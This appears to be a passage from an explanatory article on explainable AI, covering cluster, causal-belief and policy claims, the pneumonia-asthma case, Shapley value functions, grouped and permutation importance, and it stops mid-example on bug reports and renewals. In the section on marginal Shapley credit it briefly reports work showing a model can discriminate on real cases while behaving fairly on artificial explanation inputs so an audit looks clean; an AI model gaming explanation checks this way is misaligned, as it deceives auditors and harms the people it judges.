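# Correlation, causal belief and action in explanations of machine-learning outputs

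## What are the three levels of an explanation, and why separate them?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to tell people why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. The people who ask are usually about to act. A trader has to follow up an alert, a loan officer has to accept or refuse an application, and a doctor has to admit a patient or send her home. The explanation they get may be a list of properties that tend to occur together, a cause, or advice. Each needs a different kind of evidence, and good evidence that properties occur together is often poor evidence for advice.

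Chris Baber and two colleagues at the University of Birmingham named the three kinds of claim "cluster", "belief" and "policy" in 2021. They published these names in *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, a study for the UK's Centre for Research and Evidence on Security Threats (CREST). Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022) then put the scheme into a compact notation in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*.

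### Models, features and explanation methods

A machine-learning model is, in the simplest case, a formula with adjustable numbers. During training, a program changes these numbers until the formula's outputs come close to the recorded outcomes of past cases. The formula's inputs, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, are called features, and its output for a new case is called a prediction. Developers judge a model by its predictions on a test set, which consists of past cases they kept out of training.

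This kind of training optimizes only for fit. A feature can improve the fit because it causes the outcome, because it results from the outcome, or because the two share a common cause (a confounder). The finished formula doesn't show which of these relationships a feature has to the outcome.

Some formulas are short enough for a person to read. For the rest, developers use explanation methods, which are separate procedures that account for a finished model's outputs. Feature attribution gives each feature a share of the credit for an output. Shapley values, its best-known form, average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added. A counterfactual explanation states which changed inputs would have given a different output. All of these methods describe the formula, and an attribution can do so perfectly accurately without showing whether the feature has any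 effect in the world.

### The scheme

In Baber and colleagues' account, an explainer, which may be a machine, gives an explanation to an explainee. Each attends to some features of a situation, and the two selections, called situation models, need not match. Baber and colleagues call each party's reason for picking those features and leaving the others its relevance, a term they took from Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson's theory of communication. An explanation works by bringing the explainee's situation model (S₂) and relevance (R₂) towards the explainer's (S₁ and R₁), often so that the explainee will act. Either party can dispute the other's selection, and the match is only ever partial and provisional.

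Relevance may involve only one or two features. Beyond that, CREST defines three forms of relevance. A cluster is a group of features that typically occur together. A belief is a reason why such a cluster occurs. A policy justifies the belief and relates it to action. In their closing guidelines, Baber and colleagues describe the three as a statistical model, a causal model and implications for action.

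They illustrate the scheme with a training exercise for intelligence analysts. Several items of evidence mention boxes that travel by yacht and van, but they describe the contents differently, as machine parts, electricals or white powder. An analyst may believe that all the boxes hold the powder and that the harmless descriptions are there to mislead. Pointing at the boxes will get a colleague to notice them, but the colleague must also share her suspicion to be persuaded to order forensic reports on the recovered boxes.

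Baber and colleagues argue that machines' situation models are likely to consist of relations such as correlation, distance and similarity, while people's may consist of plausible causes, so a person can easily mistake the machine's correlation for a cause. CETaS's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, drew on seven months of research among assessment bodies, intelligence agencies and other departments. It found that national security decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causality. This finding concerns their attitudes and doesn't show whether they would notice a correlation presented as a cause in a report.

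### Pneumonia and asthma

The standard example of what can go wrong comes from American hospitals. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh tried to identify pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home, which would save money and spare patients with mild cases a hospital stay. The researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which patients would die, using the records of 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia. According to slides by Caruana (2017), the plan was to admit high-risk patients and send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and instructions to call the doctor if they did not improve.

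*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that one of the methods, which produced if-then rules, learned the rule HasAsthma(x) ⇒ LowerRisk(x), meaning that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula for yes-or-no outcomes, contained the same pattern. Caruana and colleagues attribute the pattern to hospital care. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, they would have withheld that treatment from people who needed it.

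Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer kind of model to the same 14,199 records and found the asthma pattern again. Theirs was a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which adds up one separate term for each feature and one for each of a few pairs of features:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The score is the logarithm of the odds of death, and 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts it to a probability. A score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% chance of dying, roughly the average in these data. Adding a term worth +1 raises that chance to about 23%. Because each term contributes to the score separately, a doctor can look at the graph for asthma, see that asthma lowers the score, and object.

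The story runs four claims together, and the hospital records bear on them very unevenly.

| Claim | Level | What the records could show |
|---|---|---|
| Among admitted patients, those with asthma died less often | Cluster | They support it directly |
| Asthmatics died less often because they got intensive care | Causal belief | Nothing: no variable records treatment |
| Asthmatics treated at home would die more often | Causal belief | Nothing: every patient was in hospital |
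| Doctors should admit asthmatics with pneumonia | Action policy | Part of what it needs, and only for patients in hospital |

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) lists all 46 of the project's variables, including age, asthma, blood pressure, laboratory values and X-ray findings. All come from the review at admission, and none records the care that followed. The intensive-care explanation must therefore have come from someone who knew how hospitals treat asthmatics, most likely the physicians on the project. Caruana and colleagues state it as fact, without figures or a named source.

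The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but other causes may also contribute. When Caruana and colleagues find that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lower the predicted risk, they suspect that such patients may get care earlier as well as more aggressively, and the same could be true of asthmatics. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a cohort study of severe sepsis, reports that 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, against 34.4% of patients without asthma. All of these patients were critically ill, so easier access to intensive care can hardly explain the whole gap. The percentages are not adjusted for age or anything else, and they concern sepsis rather than pneumonia, but they are a reason to be a little less confident in the intensive-care explanation than its many retellings are.

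The claim about treatment at home is the one that matters for safety, and the original researchers were careful about it. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), which Caruana and colleagues cite for the rule learner, states the weakness that made the asthma rule dangerous, although it does not print the rule itself. It says that any model from these data assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would not die more often at home. In an invented example, 8 in 100 asthmatics and 11 in 100 other patients die in hospital. The death rate of asthmatics at home could be 5 in 100 or 25 in 100, and the hospital records would be identical.

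The test score would not have revealed the problem either. The test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same kind of care, so a model that assigns asthmatics a low risk is accurate for them. The additive model scored best of the five methods that Caruana and colleagues compared on this task, even though it had learned the asthma pattern.

If the intensive-care account is true, asthma did lower the death rate, because it led doctors to give more care and that care saved lives. So it is slightly wrong to say, as people often do, that the correlation was not causal. Intensive care was a step between asthma and survival, whereas a confounder would have to cause both. The mistake is applying the result to a decision that would take the intensive care away. A causal belief therefore has to specify what someone would change and what would stay the same. "Asthma lowers risk" leaves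 this out, so a reader can take it as a claim about lungs or about hospital routine.

Caruana and colleagues propose to repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the score. Both repairs depend on medical knowledge from outside the data. If the term is deleted, the model scores an asthmatic like an otherwise similar patient, which still understates the danger if asthmatics are at much higher risk without hospital care. Redrawing the term requires deciding how much asthma should raise the score, which can't be determined from the records.

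People can move from a correlation to a causal belief without using a model at all. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a 2024 meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, reports a pooled odds ratio of 0.78 for death among asthmatics. In the next sentence, it says that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%". This wording treats an association as an effect and odds as risk.

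### Pearl's three rungs

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist behind much of modern causal inference, also sorts claims into three levels, and the two schemes seem to match. He and Dana Mackenzie describe his levels as the rungs of a ladder in *The Book of Why* (2018). The first rung, association, covers questions about what goes with what, such as how often admitted asthmatics died. The second, intervention, covers questions about what would happen if someone set a variable from outside, which Pearl writes as do(X = x). An example is how many asthmatics would die if doctors treated them all at home. The third, the counterfactual rung, covers questions about what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already settled, such as whether a woman who survived in intensive care would have died at home. Data from a lower rung do not answer a question on a higher one without added assumptions.

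A cluster belongs on the association rung of Pearl's ladder. A causal belief can belong on either of the other two rungs. "Intensive care lowers the death rate of asthmatics" is about an intervention, and "she survived because of intensive care" is about a counterfactual. A policy doesn't belong on any rung, because someone who knew the true answer to every question on the ladder would still not know whom to admit. She would also need to know what the hospital is trying to achieve, how bad each kind of error would be, and which actions are open to it. For example, two hospitals could agree on every causal fact about a patient and decide differently because only one has a free bed.

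A policy can also work without the top level, counterfactuals. To choose between admission and home treatment, a doctor mainly needs to know how patients like this one fare under each, which is a question about interventions. A court or the family would be more interested in what would have happened to last week's patient under the other treatment.

The rule learner of Ambrosino and colleagues shows how much goals and costs alone can change a model's output. Their program chose rules to minimise the total cost of its errors, and they varied how much it cost to call a patient low-risk who then died, relative to the opposite error. When both errors cost the same, the rules put 98.9% of the 4,352 test patients at low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When the fatal error cost 30 times as much, the rules put 34.9% at low risk, and 15 of those patients died. The training records and the medical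 knowledge of pneumonia were the same both times. The clinicians on the project wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients classified as low-risk, which the 30-to-1 rules achieved. Those rules classified only 44.6% of patients correctly, against 89.9% for the equal-cost rules, so a developer choosing by accuracy would have picked the rules that the clinicians could not use.

Even that requirement covers only deaths. Cooper and colleagues add in a footnote that a decision about where to treat someone should also consider expected illness short of death, time to recovery, whether there is family at home to help, and the patient's preferences.

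In the Birmingham scheme, counterfactual questions are instead a way to test a claim. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan and asks what would happen if her outgoings were lower by some amount. It treats the answer as a way to evaluate the model. The answer shows how the lender's software responds to a changed input. An action policy has to address whether she can cut her outgoings and whether the loan would be worth it, and the software has no data on either question.

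### Where the scheme is loose

Defining "belief" as a causal model does not fit the examples that Baber and colleagues give. Under "beliefs", they show a loan-underwriting system that lists which of the lender's rules an application has passed and which it has breached. These rules are conventions of the lender, which may rest on a view about why people default but do not state one. Breaching a rule does cause the refusal, but that is a causal claim about the software rather than about borrowers.

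A second example comes from an experiment by Morar and Baber (2017) in which people managed road traffic with advice from a computer that was sometimes wrong. The beliefs that Baber and colleagues list for this task include a definition of congestion and the belief "Computer is correct". The definition concerns how to use a word. "Computer is correct" expresses trust in a source, and a user who holds it can press the submit button without any view about what is slowing the traffic. Something like this happened in the experiment. Participants tended to treat the computer's advice as information to confirm, and they often missed that the advice referred to a different slip road or that the computer had misread the graph.

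The looseness comes from the same paper's changing definition of "belief". Early on, the paper defines a belief as anything that allows predictions about features, clusters and situations, which includes rules, definitions and trust. By the final guidelines, "belief" means only a causal model. The narrow sense, more safely called "causal belief", is more useful for judging evidence, because only a claim about why features occur together, or about what would change if one of them changed, needs causal evidence.

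The term "policy" also needs care. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, a policy is the rule the trained agent uses to pick its actions. Baber and colleagues discuss these policies under the same heading, but a learned policy is something to be explained, whereas an action policy sets out what a person should do and why.

The other difficulty concerns order. Cluster, belief and policy are better understood as kinds of claim that an explanation can make, in whatever order people reach them, than as successive steps of finding a pattern, explaining it and acting on it. The Pittsburgh project could not have followed those steps. Its aim had already made death in hospital the outcome to predict, and Cooper and colleagues report that clinical experts chose the 46 variables from more than 250 because each had a known or suspected association with death from pneumonia.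 The goal and medical opinion therefore came before any program computed a correlation, and they helped to determine which clusters anyone could find.

Baber and colleagues can reply to both complaints with the theory they built on, *Data-Frame Theory*, an account of sensemaking that the psychologist Gary Klein developed with several colleagues. A frame is an explanatory structure that accounts for the data and guides the search for more. People fit data into a frame while also fitting a frame around the data. Baber and colleagues say "features" for data and "relevance" for frame, because both of Klein's words already have fixed meanings in AI.

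On this view, frames explain why goals and beliefs affect which features a person notices. A frame need not be causal. Sieck, Klein and colleagues (2007), in *FOCUS*, studied US Army information-operations officers over three years and concluded that most people, including experts, understand a complex situation through fragments, such as local causes and effects, rules of thumb and familiar patterns of cues, rather than a full mental model. A lending rule or a settled trust in the computer could easily be one of these fragments.

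The reply is convincing as a description of how people think, but it is less useful for deciding whether an explanation is true. If a frame guides the search for data, the data found will tend to fit the frame, so that fit is weak support for it. Sieck and colleagues identify six activities, one of which is preserving a frame despite data that don't fit it. The more closely people mix noticing, believing and wanting when they form an explanation, the more reason there is to separate the claims afterwards and ask what supports each.

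Some people separate these levels by habit. Sieck and colleagues found that expert officers separated making sense of a situation from deciding what to do about it more sharply than novices did. The experts tried to understand the situation first and drew up courses of action afterwards. So it is workable to separate at least belief from policy in a demanding job. The comparison doesn't show whether the habit made the officers experts or came with the experience that did.

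## How do explanation methods group features, and when is a group real?

A cluster claim covers several features, but most explanation methods return one number per feature. This causes trouble when features correlate. Waist circumference and body mass index (BMI), for example, rise and fall together, so a model that predicts deaths can use either or both with about the same accuracy. Its list of most important features would differ in each case, even though the patients and outcomes are the same. One remedy is to report credit for the pair. The analyst then has to decide which features belong together and check that the group exists in the data, not only in the explanation.

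### Shapley credit and absent features

Lloyd Shapley proposed his formula in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In the explanation of a prediction, the features are the players and the model's output for one case is the payoff. For a model with M features, the credit of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before j. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output from also learning feature j. The credits of all the features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output.

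The formula leaves v open, and a model can't run with half of its inputs missing. An analyst has to fill the gaps with values from other cases, and there are two common ways to choose them. The marginal value function draws the absent features independently of the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

The conditional value function draws them only from cases that share the present values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

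If the only known feature is an age of six, the marginal function will sometimes fill in "retired" for employment, but the conditional function never will. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the two functions agree only when the features are independent. A user may not know which function an algorithm uses. KernelSHAP, a widely used algorithm, is an example, according to Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Its inventors defined its credits with the conditional function, but the algorithm approximates them by assuming independence, which amounts to using the marginal function.

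A model with two features shows how much this choice can matter. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, the features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The case to explain has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, so its output is 1, compared with an average of 0. When x₁ is known, both the marginal and the conditional function give 1. They differ when only x₂ is known. The marginal function draws x₁ without regard to x₂, which gives an expected output of 0. The conditional function gives 0.9, because x₁ averages 0.9 among cases with x₂ = 1. The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added.

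| Order | Marginal credit of x₁ | Marginal credit of x₂ | Conditional credit of x₁ | Conditional credit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

So x₂ gets 45% of the conditional credit, even though the model doesn't use x₂. As the correlation approaches 1, the split approaches 50/50. Together, the two features get 1 under both functions, because neither function has to fill in a value when both features are present, and both functions return the average output when both features are absent.

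Conditional credit also depends on how many correlated columns the analyst includes, as Kumar and colleagues show with an exact copy of a feature. In the example above, adding a copy of x₂ lowers the credit of x₁ from 0.55 to 0.40 and gives each of the two identical columns 0.30. The columns that the model ignores now hold 60% of the credit, although neither the model nor the case has changed. Kumar and colleagues point out that this can affect fairness audits. If a harmless-looking feature is a perfect stand-in for a sensitive one, two auditors of the same model can get different numbers because only one of them counts the two as separate features.

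### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither value function is right in general. They call marginal credit true to the model because it gives nothing to a feature that the formula ignores. They call conditional credit true to the data because it reflects the information a feature carries about the output, even if the formula doesn't use that feature.

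Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with US health survey records of 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without using BMI. When they added BMI to the list of features to explain, marginal credit gave it zero, while conditional credit gave it a share and reduced the shares of the other features. An engineer looking for a fault in the formula would call this an error, but an auditor who suspects that a lender's model reconstructs a sensitive feature from its correlates would want to see it. Chen and colleagues concede, however, that a plain correlation analysis would also find such stand-ins.

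Two further experiments were meant to show that each function works better for the purpose it suits. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which borrowers on a lending website would default. They then changed each applicant's features to the average value one at a time, starting with those that had the most credit. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ordered the features by marginal credit. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the marginal credit of a feature in a linear score is βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ), its coefficient times its distance from the mean, and that is exactly how far the score moves when the feature is set to its mean. The experiment does show a real defect of conditional credit for this purpose, since it can lead an applicant to change a feature that the formula doesn't contain.

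The second experiment is more informative. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Ranking the genes by conditional credit recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal credit, whatever the length of the list. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated set and drop the rest, so a gene that affects the response can get a coefficient of zero. Conditional credit still gives such a gene some credit, but it also credits genes that have no effect and are only correlated with one that does. The ranking is therefore best used as a list of candidates for further tests, as Chen and colleagues intend.

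Others defend marginal credit on causal grounds. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) finds that, for linear models, a causal version of the credit equals marginal credit when a confounder accounts for the correlation.

Kumar and colleagues are more critical and call the choice between conditional and marginal credit a catch-22. Conditional credit requires estimating how every subset of features predicts the rest, so the explanation depends on modelling that isn't part of the original model. Marginal credit requires running the model on combinations of feature values that don't occur. For example, if a developer has built a feature x₃ by multiplying x₁ by x₂, nearly every marginal draw will violate that equation. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others showing that a model can exploit this weakness by discriminating on real cases but not on the artificial ones, so that the explanation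 makes it look fair.

Some of the objections hold even when all features are independent. If a model multiplies features that each average zero, every feature gets the same credit. For example, if x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. In another example, the model is f = 2 − (x − 1)², so a person at x = 1 has the highest possible score. Her feature gets a credit of +2, which she could easily read as a reason to raise it further, but doing so would lower her score.

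Chen and colleagues defend Shapley values but don't answer these objections, since their experiments use linear models, where such problems can't arise. But the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Kumar and colleagues allow for narrow settings in which the credits have a clear interpretation, and Chen and colleagues describe two such settings.

Grouping resolved the disagreement between marginal and conditional credit in the two-feature example only because there were no other features. Suppose a third feature, x₃, also equals 1 and correlates at 0.6 with each of the others, while the model is still f = x₁. Marginal credit gives the pair 1 and x₃ nothing. Under the conditional function, x₃ alone predicts an output of 0.6, so the pair gets 0.70 and x₃ gets 0.30. The two methods now disagree about how to divide credit between the pair and x₃, instead of within the pair. This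 disagreement would disappear only if the group were independent of every feature outside it, and in many real tables the only such group is the full set of features.

### Ways of forming groups

Correlation clustering uses only the data, so it produces the same groups whatever model the analyst wants to explain. She computes the correlation r for every pair of features and converts it into a distance, such as 1 − |r|. A program then repeatedly merges the two closest features or groups until they form a single tree. The analyst chooses whether the program measures the distance between two groups by their nearest members, their farthest members or the average. She also chooses the height at which to cut the tree, which determines the final groups. These groups are clusters in the CREST sense.

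Once she has groups, she can apply the Shapley formula to them. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) treat each group as one player, which also makes the computation feasible. Putting 50 features into 5 groups reduces the computation needed for the sum by a factor of more than 10¹³. They suggest grouping features by dependence, as above, or by type. For a model of house prices, the types could be the building itself, luxury amenities, locality, surroundings and past sales. They say that there is no gold standard for grouping, and that it may help to explain the same prediction under several groupings. A group formed by type need not be a cluster. For example, a wine cellar and a swimming pool both count as luxury amenities even if few houses have both.

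Many readers of a feature-attribution chart will add up the bars that seem to belong together. Jullum and colleagues prove that this gives the same answer as treating the group as one player if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group, and the groups are independent of one another. In the three-feature example the groups are not independent, and the conditional credits of x₁ and x₂ add up to 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the pair as a single player. The sum is larger because, when x₁ and x₂ are separate players, at least one of them is more likely to come before x₃ in the ordering and receive the credit that they share with it.

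Owen values, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, give credit to single features while taking groups into account. They average each feature's contribution only over the orders in which the members of a group enter consecutively. With x₁ and x₂ as a group, this rules out the two orders in which x₃ comes between them and leaves four of the six. The Owen values of the three features are 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30, and the first two add up to the pair's 0.70.

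PartitionSHAP, part of the SHAP software library, extends this to a tree of groups. It divides the credit between the two main branches, then divides each branch's share between its own two branches, and continues down to single features. It needs far fewer runs of the model than the full formula because it skips all orders that would break up a branch, but the credits then depend on the tree. For text, the default tree joins neighbouring words first, so a "not" and the adjective it negates several words later may be joined only in a large branch that includes many other words.

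Grouped permutation importance is about a whole dataset instead of one output. It measures how much less accurate the model becomes when a group loses its connection to the outcome. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, define it for a group G as

GPFI_G = E[ L(f(X̃_G, X_−G), Y) ] − E[ L(f(X), Y) ]

Here L is the error measure, X_−G is the features outside the group, and X̃_G is a copy of the group's features taken from other cases. In practice, a program shuffles the group's columns together, so a patient receives both the waist measurement and the BMI of one other patient. This preserves the relation between the two features but removes their relation to the outcome and to all features outside the group.

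The importance of a group can differ greatly from the sum of its members' importances. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂, the model has learned this exactly, and the features again have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. Shuffling either feature alone raises the mean squared error by 2, and shuffling both together raises it by 7.6. If the outcome is x₁ − x₂ instead, shuffling either feature alone still raises the error by 2, but shuffling both together raises it by only 0.4, because the two nearly cancel in real cases. The single-feature scores are the same in both situations, so they can't show which one holds.

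Finally, people can choose the groups themselves. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for doing this with the text given to a language model. A user starts from words, sentences or paragraphs and marks phrases she wants to treat as units. The tool removes some units, gets ten answers from the model to the remaining text, and counts how many meet a condition she has set, such as containing the word "no". It repeats this many times to estimate a Shapley value for each unit.

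In the worked example, GPT-4o mini decided not to recommend a restaurant to a customer. The restaurant serves only steak tartare, and the customer loves steak but won't eat raw meat. When the user assigned credit by sentence, the two sentences with these facts got the most. The user then cut the sentences into phrases, and the fidelity score rose from 0.77 to 0.96. This score measures how quickly the answer changes when the program deletes the units with the most credit first, and how quickly it returns when the program puts them back. The user concluded that the model had followed the correct reasoning, but the scores show only that the answer depended on these phrases. A model that had merely learned to associate "tartare" and "raw" with a refusal might well get similar scores.

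Boyle and colleagues tested the tool in two stages. In the first, ten people, six of them with experience in machine learning, made explanations for five kinds of task and rated the tool on a scale from 1 to 7. Novices rated it lower than experienced users did for ease of use (3.0 against 5.0) but slightly higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8). In the second stage, four experts compared these explanations with those from two automatic methods, PartitionSHAP and MExGen, the latter of which starts from large units and splits only the one with the most credit. They judged the human-made explanation most helpful in 64% of comparisons, MExGen's in 28% and PartitionSHAP's in 8%. On one task, finding errors in a prompt, PartitionSHAP tied with the human-made explanations.

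Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that four judges are very few. The bigger limitation is that the experts reported which explanation seemed most informative, and people who speak the same language tend to like the same phrases. The researchers did not test whether two users would mark the same groups, or whether the model treats a marked phrase as a unit. The fidelity score is only a partial safeguard because it is calculated by deleting text, and so were the credits it is used to check. Boyle and colleagues also acknowledge this circularity.

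### Checking a group

A group can be real in the data, meaning that its features occur together in new cases as well as old ones, or real in the model, meaning that the output depends on the features jointly. In the two-feature example, x₁ and x₂ form a strong cluster in the data, but the model uses only one of them. A group can also be real only in the model, such as when the product of two uncorrelated inputs determines the output. Each check below addresses one of these two senses.

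An analyst can test a group based on co-occurrence by looking for it again in other data. She can set aside some cases, form the groups on the rest, and see whether the same features still correlate in the held-out cases. She can also draw many samples of rows with replacement, repeat the clustering on each, and count how often two features land in the same group. A pair grouped together in 95% of samples is better supported than one grouped together in 55%, even if the original tree grouped both pairs. Research on group credit covers this step less than scoring. Au and colleagues, for example, suggest recomputing a group's score on the held-out part of each resample, but they take the group as given in their definition. A narrow error margin around a group's importance doesn't show that the same group would appear again in other data.

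Comparison with shuffled data shows how much grouping to expect from chance. Shuffling each column separately keeps every feature's values but destroys all relations between features, so any groups the procedure still finds are accidental. Real groups should be clearly tighter than these. The comparison matters most when there are many features and few cases. With 1,000 unrelated, normally distributed features and 50 patients, roughly a hundred of the 499,500 pairs will correlate above 0.5 or below −0.5 by chance. Shuffling the outcome instead and retraining the model shows how much importance a group can get when there is nothing to predict. A group can be tighter than those found in the shuffled columns and still get no more importance than it would with a shuffled outcome.

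Retraining shows whether a group's importance belongs to one fitted model or to most models that fit well. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) compared three models of house prices on a standard dataset with 506 entries for the Boston area. The models explained 92%, 85% and 80% of the variation in held-out prices. The neural network relied most on the property tax rate and access to highways. The random forest, which averages many decision trees, relied most on the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. Anyone who saw only one of these models could easily mistake the features it relied on most for the ones that matter in the housing market. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a more thorough approach by Fisher and others, who compute a feature's importance for every model whose accuracy is close to the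 best and report the range. The same method works for a group. When two models differ only in which of two correlated features they use, the group's range will be much narrower than that of either feature.

Removing the whole group tests whether other features can replace it. In the example where the outcome is x₁ + x₂, a developer who leaves out x₂ and retrains raises the mean squared error by only 0.19, because the new model uses x₁ to predict the contribution of both features. Leaving out x₁ instead has the same effect. If she concluded that neither feature matters and left out both, the error would rise by 3.8, twenty times as much. High correlation can therefore make every feature in a group look dispensable when the group is not.

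Shuffling columns takes less computation than retraining, but Hooker and Mentch's *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019; published with Zhou in 2021) shows that shuffling one feature at a time is misleading when features are correlated. If x₁ and x₂ nearly always move together, the training data contain almost no cases with a high x₁ and a low x₂. Shuffling x₁ alone creates many of them, so the importance score depends heavily on the model's outputs for cases unlike any it learned from. In the paper's example, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy would have to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

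Hooker and Mentch measured how correlation distorts feature rankings in simulations where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were correlated, at 0.9. With 2,000 cases per simulation, random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above the other three features with a weight of 1, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked all the features correctly. When they made all features independent, the three kinds of model agreed.

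The mechanism is easiest to follow in the random forest. Each tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases that fall into the same box as the new case. For an impossible case with a high x₁ and a low x₂, the nearest training cases are high on both features or low on both, and different trees use different ones. In a second simulation, the outcome depended only on x₁. The forest learned this where there was data, but in the empty corners its predictions also varied with x₂, so shuffling made the irrelevant x₂ look important. Neural networks do not sort cases into boxes, and their predictions in the empty corners vary greatly between training runs.

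Borgonovo and colleagues found larger distortions in the Boston data. In a linear regression with interaction terms, shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the mean squared error by about 220. The prices have a variance of only 84, so the model did far worse with the shuffled data than if it had predicted the average price for every house. When they allowed only shuffles that kept the feature consistent with the others, the increase fell to 0.72. Marginal Shapley values have the same problem. For a house with a price of 8.8 and a prediction of 6.0, both in thousands of dollars, the tax rate got a credit of 448, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was −1,000. Access to highways, which correlates at about 0.9 with the tax rate in these data, got credits as low as −400 for some houses. Much of this might cancel if the two features got credit as a pair, but Borgonovo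 and colleagues didn't try it.

Their repair is to predict each feature from the others, on a scale that gives every feature a normal distribution, and then shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. They prove that this produces realistic cases if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula, which may not be true of real data. Their second repair relies on the same assumption, but it gave the zoning feature an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 under the first. When two reasonable corrections differ by a factor of 75, it is hard to trust the size of either number, though both indicate that the original 220 was far too high.

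Hooker and Mentch recommend four alternatives, which use different combinations of removing a feature, drawing it conditionally on the others, and retraining. In their simulations, all four produced similar rankings and gave x₁ and x₂ less importance as the correlation rose, since each feature could then stand in for the other. Borgonovo and colleagues treat this lower value as the correct one. In their version of the ten-feature simulation, the true importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation goes from 0 to 0.9, while its weight in the formula stays at 1. The dispute about being true to the model or to the data therefore applies here too. Someone who asks how strongly the formula responds to x₁ needs a different number from someone who asks what x₁ adds to the other features, and better shuffling won't change that. Hooker and Mentch's most reliable diagnostic is to remove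 or shuffle pairs of features jointly and then retrain.

Shuffling a group as a block avoids impossible combinations within the group. It can still create impossible combinations between the group and any outside feature that correlates with it, for the same reason that x₃ received some of the pair's conditional credit. An analyst can enlarge the group until it has little correlation with the features outside it, but a very large group is less informative about the prediction.

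A group that passes all these checks is a dependable pattern in data like the analyst's, but she still doesn't know whether it would appear elsewhere or why its features go together. The link between asthma and survival in the pneumonia records would have done well on most of these checks, since three kinds of model found it. But resampling those records can't show how asthmatics would fare at home, because every resample contains only hospital patients. Similarly, in the two-feature example, the correlation of 0.9 could arise because x₁ affects x₂, because x₂ affects x₁, or because something unrecorded affects both, and every credit and error would be the same in all three cases.

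## What does a causal belief about a prediction claim, and how can it be tested?

Suppose a software company trains a model to predict which subscribers will renew, and an analyst notices that it gives higher scores to customers who have reported bugs. She tells her colleagues that bug reports drive renewal. They could take this to mean that an entry in the bug-report column raises the model's score, or that reporting a bug makes a customer more likely to stay. She can test the first claim by changing the entry in some customers' records and running the model again. This doesn't test the second claim, because editing the records doesn't change what the customers do.

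Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, describes the same ambiguity in a medical case. A model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease although he has no symptoms, and his doctor wants to know why. If the diagnosis disappears when she lowers the heart rate in Jack's record and changes nothing else, then the recorded heart rate caused the model's output. In Jack's body, however, heart rate may only be a sign of whatever causes the disease. Watson calls these the model level and the system level, and points out that the explanations at the two levels can differ even when the model predicts perfectly.

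### Bug reports and renewals

The gap can be large. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 customers. Half are heavy users, who run into more bugs and report more of them.

| Customers | Number | Renewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users who reported a bug | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Heavy users who did not | 100 | 90 | 90% |
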